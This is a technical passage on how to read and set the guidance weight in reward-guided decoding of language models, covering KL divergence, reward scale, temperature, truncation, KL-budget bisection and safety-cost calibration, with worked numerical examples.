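A strong KL penalty also preserves the base model's faults. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment*, give the example of a model that writes a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10%. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At $w = 1$, the neutral answer's probability rises only to 23%. Replacing the rewards with 0 and 3 raises it to 69%. With two responses, this is the same as tripling the weight on the original rewards.

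To limit the risk of exploiting errors in the learned reward, they restrict the shaped reward to between 0 and a maximum $b$, which keeps the divergence below $wb$. They prove that the best shaped reward gives $b$ to responses whose learned reward is above the resulting policy's mean and 0 to those below it. In tests judged by GPT-4, a smoothed version of this shaped reward won or tied against every baseline more than 66% of the time on average.

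The proof assumes that the learned reward is the user's true preference, so the method can still fail when that reward is wrong. In the four-response example, the threshold stays below 2 while $wb$ is less than about 6.31, so C and D get the same shaped reward. As $wb$ rises past that value, the threshold passes 2, only D earns the reward, and the mean true reward drops from 1.81 to −1.55.

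## Reading and setting the numerical value of the weight

The guidance weight $w$ is measured in nats per unit of reward, so the effect of a weight of 2 can range from slight to dominant, depending on the decoder. The effective weight also depends on decoder settings such as temperature, so the relation $w = 1/\beta$ may not hold even when the prefix score is perfect.

### The scale of the reward

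Only differences in reward matter, and doubling every reward doubles the effective weight. A weight of 1 on a 0-to-10 scale therefore has the same effect as a weight of 10 on a 0-to-1 scale.

In a reward model trained on human comparisons, a gap of 1 predicts a 73% preference, but this doesn't give the reward a natural unit, because noisy labels shrink the gaps. If annotators give the wrong label a quarter of the time, an 88% preference appears in the data as 69%. The model then learns a gap of 0.8 instead of 2, and the same $w$ steers less than half as strongly.

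Even within one paper, the effect of a given weight can depend on the reward. Mudgal and colleagues use $\log(\text{response length}/1{,}024)$ as one of their rewards. At $w = 1$, this doubles the odds of a response relative to one half as long. For dialogue, their reward is the log-probability that a classifier assigns to a response being good, so $w = 1$ multiplies each response's probability, before normalization, by the classifier's probability that it is good.

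The product $w\sigma$ is more comparable than $w$ alone, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward among the base model's responses to the same prompt. Rescaling the reward and adjusting $w$ to compensate leaves $w\sigma$ unchanged. If the rewards are normally distributed, the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the base model is $(w\sigma)^2/2$ nats.

For other rewards the formula is only a rough guide. For a pass-or-fail reward with a 50% success rate and $w = 10$, it gives 12.5 nats, but the true divergence is 0.69. With a 5% success rate and $w = 3$, it gives 0.21 nats, but the true divergence is 0.87.

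The standard deviation has to be computed from responses to the same prompt. Reward models often score all responses to some prompts higher than all responses to others, and those differences cancel during decoding. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt and the prompts' average rewards have a standard deviation of 3, the pooled standard deviation is 3.2. At $w = 1$, using the pooled value would give a predicted KL divergence of 5 nats instead of 0.5.

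In token-level guidance, noise in the prefix scores also increases the KL divergence from the base model. If the score is the exact expected reward, the variances of its changes from token to token add up to the variance of the final reward, and noise adds to that total. With $\sigma = 1$, $w = 1$ and independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each candidate's score, the divergence over a 300-token response is about 2 nats, 1.5 of them from noise.

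### Translating the symbols

The table converts the notation of five methods. The last two columns use each paper's own symbols.

| Source | Method | Symbols in the paper | Guidance weight | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mudgal and colleagues | Controlled Decoding | $\lambda$ multiplies the expected reward | $\lambda$ | $1/\lambda$, for one token at a time |
| Liu and colleagues | DeRa | $\beta$ is the training coefficient, $\lambda$ the mixing parameter | $\lambda/\beta$ | $\beta/\lambda$ |
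| Zhou and colleagues | Q♯ | $\eta$ multiplies the divergence | $1/\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Rashid and colleagues | Reward model trained on prefixes | $\beta$ multiplies the score | $\beta$ | $1/\beta$, separately for each prefix length |
| Khanov and colleagues | ARGS, greedy version | $w$ multiplies the score | $w$ | none |

Rashid and colleagues list $\beta = 1.5$ for summaries and $\beta = 2$ for dialogue. These are weights, so the corresponding KL coefficients are 0.67 and 0.5. In Q♯, $\eta = 0.1$ corresponds to a weight of 10, but on pass-or-fail rewards $\sigma$ is at most 0.5, so $w\sigma$ is at most 5.

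Khanov and colleagues chose ARGS weights of 1.5 for LLaMA and 2 for OPT models because these gave the highest average reward on validation data. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* used ARGS as a baseline with a weight of 1 on a dialogue benchmark and 0.5 on four others. These weights can't be used to compare how strongly each decoder steers without the standard deviation of each reward.

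### Temperature

Most decoders apply the temperature $\tau$ after adding the guidance score $s$. The temperature then divides both terms:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left[\frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + w s}{\tau}\right] \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{1/\tau}\, e^{(w/\tau)\, s}$$

Applying a temperature $\tau$ after adding the weighted score gives a weight of $w/\tau$ on a base model whose next-token probabilities have been raised to the power $1/\tau$. In the four-word example with a score of 1 for "the", lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 at $w = 1$ raises the probability of "the" from 0.57 to 0.78 and the divergence from 0.12 to 0.46 nats. A developer who wants a weight of $w$ on the sharpened base model can multiply the score by $w\tau$ before applying the temperature.

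Changing $\beta$ alone cannot reproduce this effect. The KL penalty has two parts, one that favors text that is probable under the base model and one that favors randomness. In the token-level problem, temperature multiplies only the second part by $\tau$. The correct prefix score also changes, because the soft value must average over the sharpened model's completions, with weight $w/\tau$.

Sharpening each token also differs from sharpening whole responses. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that low-temperature sampling is not equivalent to raising the base model's whole-response probabilities to a power, normalizing them, and sampling from the result. Low-temperature sampling gives too much probability to tokens with many improbable continuations. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), a temperature of 0.5 gives probability 0.308 to answers that begin with the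 token whose continuation is more uncertain, while squaring the whole-response probabilities gives 0.213. The same figures arise if that token has probability 0.4 and two equally likely endings, and the other token has endings with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

### Greedy decoding

Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest value of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + ws$. It doesn't correspond to any KL coefficient, because at any finite weight the tilted distribution gives positive probability to every response the base model can produce. The weight still determines how much log-probability a higher score can offset: one unit of score offsets $w$ units of log-probability. In the four-word example, "the" trails "all" by 0.3 in log-probability, so the choice switches from "all" to "the" at $w = 0.3$ and stays the same at all higher weights.

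Even without guidance, greedy decoding diverges from the base model, with a KL divergence equal to the negative log-probability of the one response it produces. ARGS therefore compares two decoders, at $w = 0$ and $w = 1.5$, that may both be very far from ordinary sampling.

### Keeping only the most probable tokens

Many guided decoders consider only the $k$ most probable tokens, or the nucleus, which is the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95. A decoder that truncates before adding the scores tilts the truncated base model. The relation $w = 1/\beta$ can still hold, but $\beta$ is then the coefficient on the KL divergence from the truncated model, and the soft values must average over that model's completions.

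Restricting sampling to a subset of tokens creates a minimum divergence from the original model at any guidance weight. *Expanding the Decision Space of Pretrained Models through Structured Re-Decoding* (2026) derives that restricting a distribution to a set with base probability $p$ produces a divergence of at least $-\log p$ nats. A 0.95 nucleus can therefore add up to 0.051 nats per token, or 15 nats over 300 tokens, before any guidance. The amount is usually lower, because the kept tokens often have a total probability well above 0.95.

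### Base models already tuned on the reward

If earlier training tilted the base model by the same reward, the weights add, as with *Transfer Q*. When both tilts are exact, the total weight relative to the original model is $1/\beta_0 + w$, where $\beta_0$ is the KL coefficient used in training. If training used a different reward, the two tilts still multiply, but no single weight describes the result.

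Divergences don't add in the same way. With $\beta_0 = 0.1$, $w = 5$ and normal rewards with $\sigma = 0.2$, the tuned model is 2 nats from the original, and the guided model is 4.5 nats from the original but 0.5 nats from the tuned model. A developer who measures divergence only from the tuned model will see a small change and miss that guidance more than doubled the divergence from the original.

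### Choosing the weight from a KL budget

A developer can avoid most of these complications by choosing an average divergence and searching for the weight that produces it:

1. Sample responses to a representative set of prompts with guidance at a trial weight, using the temperature and truncation planned for deployment.
2. At every position, compute the exact KL divergence between the next-token distribution the decoder sampled from and the original base model's.
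3. Add these divergences along each response, as the chain rule allows, and average the totals over all responses.
4. Raise the weight if the average is below the budget and lower it if the average is above, halving the interval each time.

The bisection works because the divergence of the tilted distribution never falls as $w$ grows. With approximate decoders, the divergence can fall, as it did for the expected-reward decoder on the two-branch tree, so it is safer to check several weights before starting the bisection.

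For the exact decoder on that tree, with a budget of 1 nat and a starting interval from 1 to 5, the search goes as follows:

| Trial weight | KL from base (nats) | Next interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.53 | 3 to 5 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 3 to 4 |
| 3.5 | 0.86 | 3.5 to 4 |
| 3.75 | 1.06 | 3.5 to 3.75 |
| 3.625 | 0.96 | 3.625 to 3.75 |

At $w = 3$, the first token contributes 0.017 nats. The second contributes 0.872 nats on the right branch and nothing on the left. The decoder takes the right branch 59% of the time, so the average total is 0.53 nats.

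With 100 sampled responses, this estimate has a standard error of 0.04 nats, so more bisection steps would mostly fit noise. Averaging the log-ratios of whole responses would require about nine times as many samples for the same precision. The exact next-token sums are the estimator of Amini and colleagues, who noted in 2025 that it was not yet widely used in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

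A bound from Wang and colleagues' work on reward shaping gives a rough starting value for the weight. If scores lie between 0 and $B$ and responses have at most $T$ tokens, the divergence of ARGS or Controlled Decoding is at most $wTB$. For small weights, Hoeffding's lemma gives the tighter limit $T(wB)^2/8$. With $B = 1$, $T = 128$ and a budget of 6 nats, any weight up to 0.61 is certain to keep the divergence within the budget, so the search can start at 0.61.

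### Different prompts under one weight

A single weight produces different divergences on different prompts, which is right when the budget limits the average divergence, because all prompts then share one multiplier. Standardizing the reward separately for each prompt would undo this by giving every prompt the same $w\sigma$. That makes sense only if a unit of reward means different things on different prompts. A developer can instead keep one $w$ and report it multiplied by the root-mean-square of the prompts' reward standard deviations. For two equally common prompts with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4, the root-mean-square is 0.29.

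Some applications need to limit the KL divergence for each prompt, not just the average over prompts. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for reducing copyright risk, divides a total budget evenly over the maximum number of tokens and carries forward any unused allowance. With 6 nats for 300 tokens, the base allowance is 0.02 nats per token. If the first 100 tokens use 0.005 nats each, later tokens can use an extra 1.5 nats beyond their own allowance. The total divergence for each prompt provably stays within the budget. A guided decoder that followed this scheme would need a different weight at each step, so no single $\beta$ would describe it.

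### Deriving a safety trade-off from a limit

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, which Chittepu and colleagues introduced in July 2026, takes $\beta$ as given and calibrates a different number, $\lambda$. A developer has a reward $r$ for helpfulness and a harmfulness score $c$, and wants the average of $c$ to stay below a limit $c_{\max}$. The method replaces the reward with $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of harmfulness.

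For each $\lambda$, the optimal policy is the distribution tilted by the combined reward. Its expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so a binary search finds the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps the cost within the limit. The search reweights responses already drawn from the base model, so it doesn't need to generate new text. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 resampled datasets, which took about two minutes, and chose a value near the top of the resulting range as a precaution.

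In tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with best-of-20, $\lambda$ rose from 0.07 to 1.66 as the cost limit tightened from −3.5 to −4.25. At a limit of −4.5, $\lambda$ jumped to 17.4, and at −5 the problem had no solution for the base model. The measured cost was below the limit in every feasible case.

The theory behind the method is weaker than this result. Chittepu and colleagues describe the calibration as exact for best-of-n, but best-of-n has no $\beta$ and only approximates the tilted distribution. They also prove an error bound that is too loose to help at this sample size. If the combined reward can range from $-2\beta$ to $2\beta$, the bound on the error in expected cost is more than 300 times the largest possible cost.

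They call the method a heuristic when it is applied to token-level decoders, which they ran at $w = 2$. That value matches the calibration only if $\beta = 0.5$. Changing $\lambda$ at a fixed $w$ also changes the strength of guidance. If reward and cost are uncorrelated and both have a standard deviation of 1, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 increases the standard deviation of $r - \lambda c$ from 1 to 2.2. If this combined reward is normally distributed, the tilted distribution's KL divergence at $w = 2$ would rise from 2 to 10 nats. A comparison across values of $\lambda$ therefore mixes the effects of a stricter safety preference and stronger steering.

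### When the result hardly changes with the weight

In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) standardize the reward before decoding. They trained a small language model to write molecules as strings of characters, with or without being given a list of desired properties. To guide it toward a new reward, they sample property lists from real molecules. For each candidate token, they compute how much each list raises the token's log-probability, then average these changes, weighted by the lists' standardized rewards.

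When the changes are small, this average approximates the token's effect on expected reward, in standard deviations. The multiplier $\gamma$ then corresponds to $w\sigma$. The approximation ignores how the molecule written so far affects which properties are still likely.

Peysakhovich and Berman tried multipliers of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on 24 reward functions. The reward rose somewhat from 1 to 2 and didn't change after that. With an exact score and normally distributed rewards, going from 2 to 8 would quadruple the gain, so something other than the multiplier must have limited it.

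One likely cause is truncation. The decoder kept only tokens in the base model's 0.95 nucleus, so the multiplier had no effect at steps where only one token survived. The decoder also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which made a nominal multiplier of 2 an effective 2.9. If two tokens survive with base probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, and the second token's score is higher by 1, the decoder picks the second token 89% of the time at a nominal multiplier of 2 and over 99% at 4, so raising it to 8 changes almost nothing.

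Other kinds of truncation don't produce the same flatness. Rashid and colleagues varied the weight in summarization with the number of candidates fixed. With 10 candidates, the average reward was 3.35 at a weight of 1, 3.88 at both 1.5 and 2, and 2.65 at 2.5. With 5 candidates, it also fell sharply at 2.5. They report that the reward drops at 2.5 for every number of candidates, but in their table it rises from 2.21 to 2.88 with 15 candidates.

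Keeping a fixed number of candidates may be riskier because it retains improbable tokens even when the base model puts nearly all its probability on one token. If the top token has probability 0.98 and a second token has probability 0.001 but a score higher by 4, the top token is about 18 times as likely to be chosen at $w = 1$. At $w = 2.5$, the second token is about 22 times as likely. A 0.95 nucleus would have removed the second token.

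Flat results can also come from the evaluation. When GPT-4o-mini judged the best-of-20 responses from Chittepu and colleagues, its ratings barely changed with $\lambda$, although the reward and cost models showed a clear trade-off. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized models. A judge that barely distinguishes the two qualities will miss a trade-off between them.

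When the reward stops rising as the weight increases, measuring the divergence from the base model helps show why. If the divergence has also levelled off, the decoder has probably run out of alternatives, and raising the weight further does little. If the divergence keeps growing, the extra weight is moving the model away from its base without increasing the reward, and the smallest weight on the plateau is the better choice. With a proxy reward, the best weight may be smaller still, since the true reward can peak before the measured one levels off.
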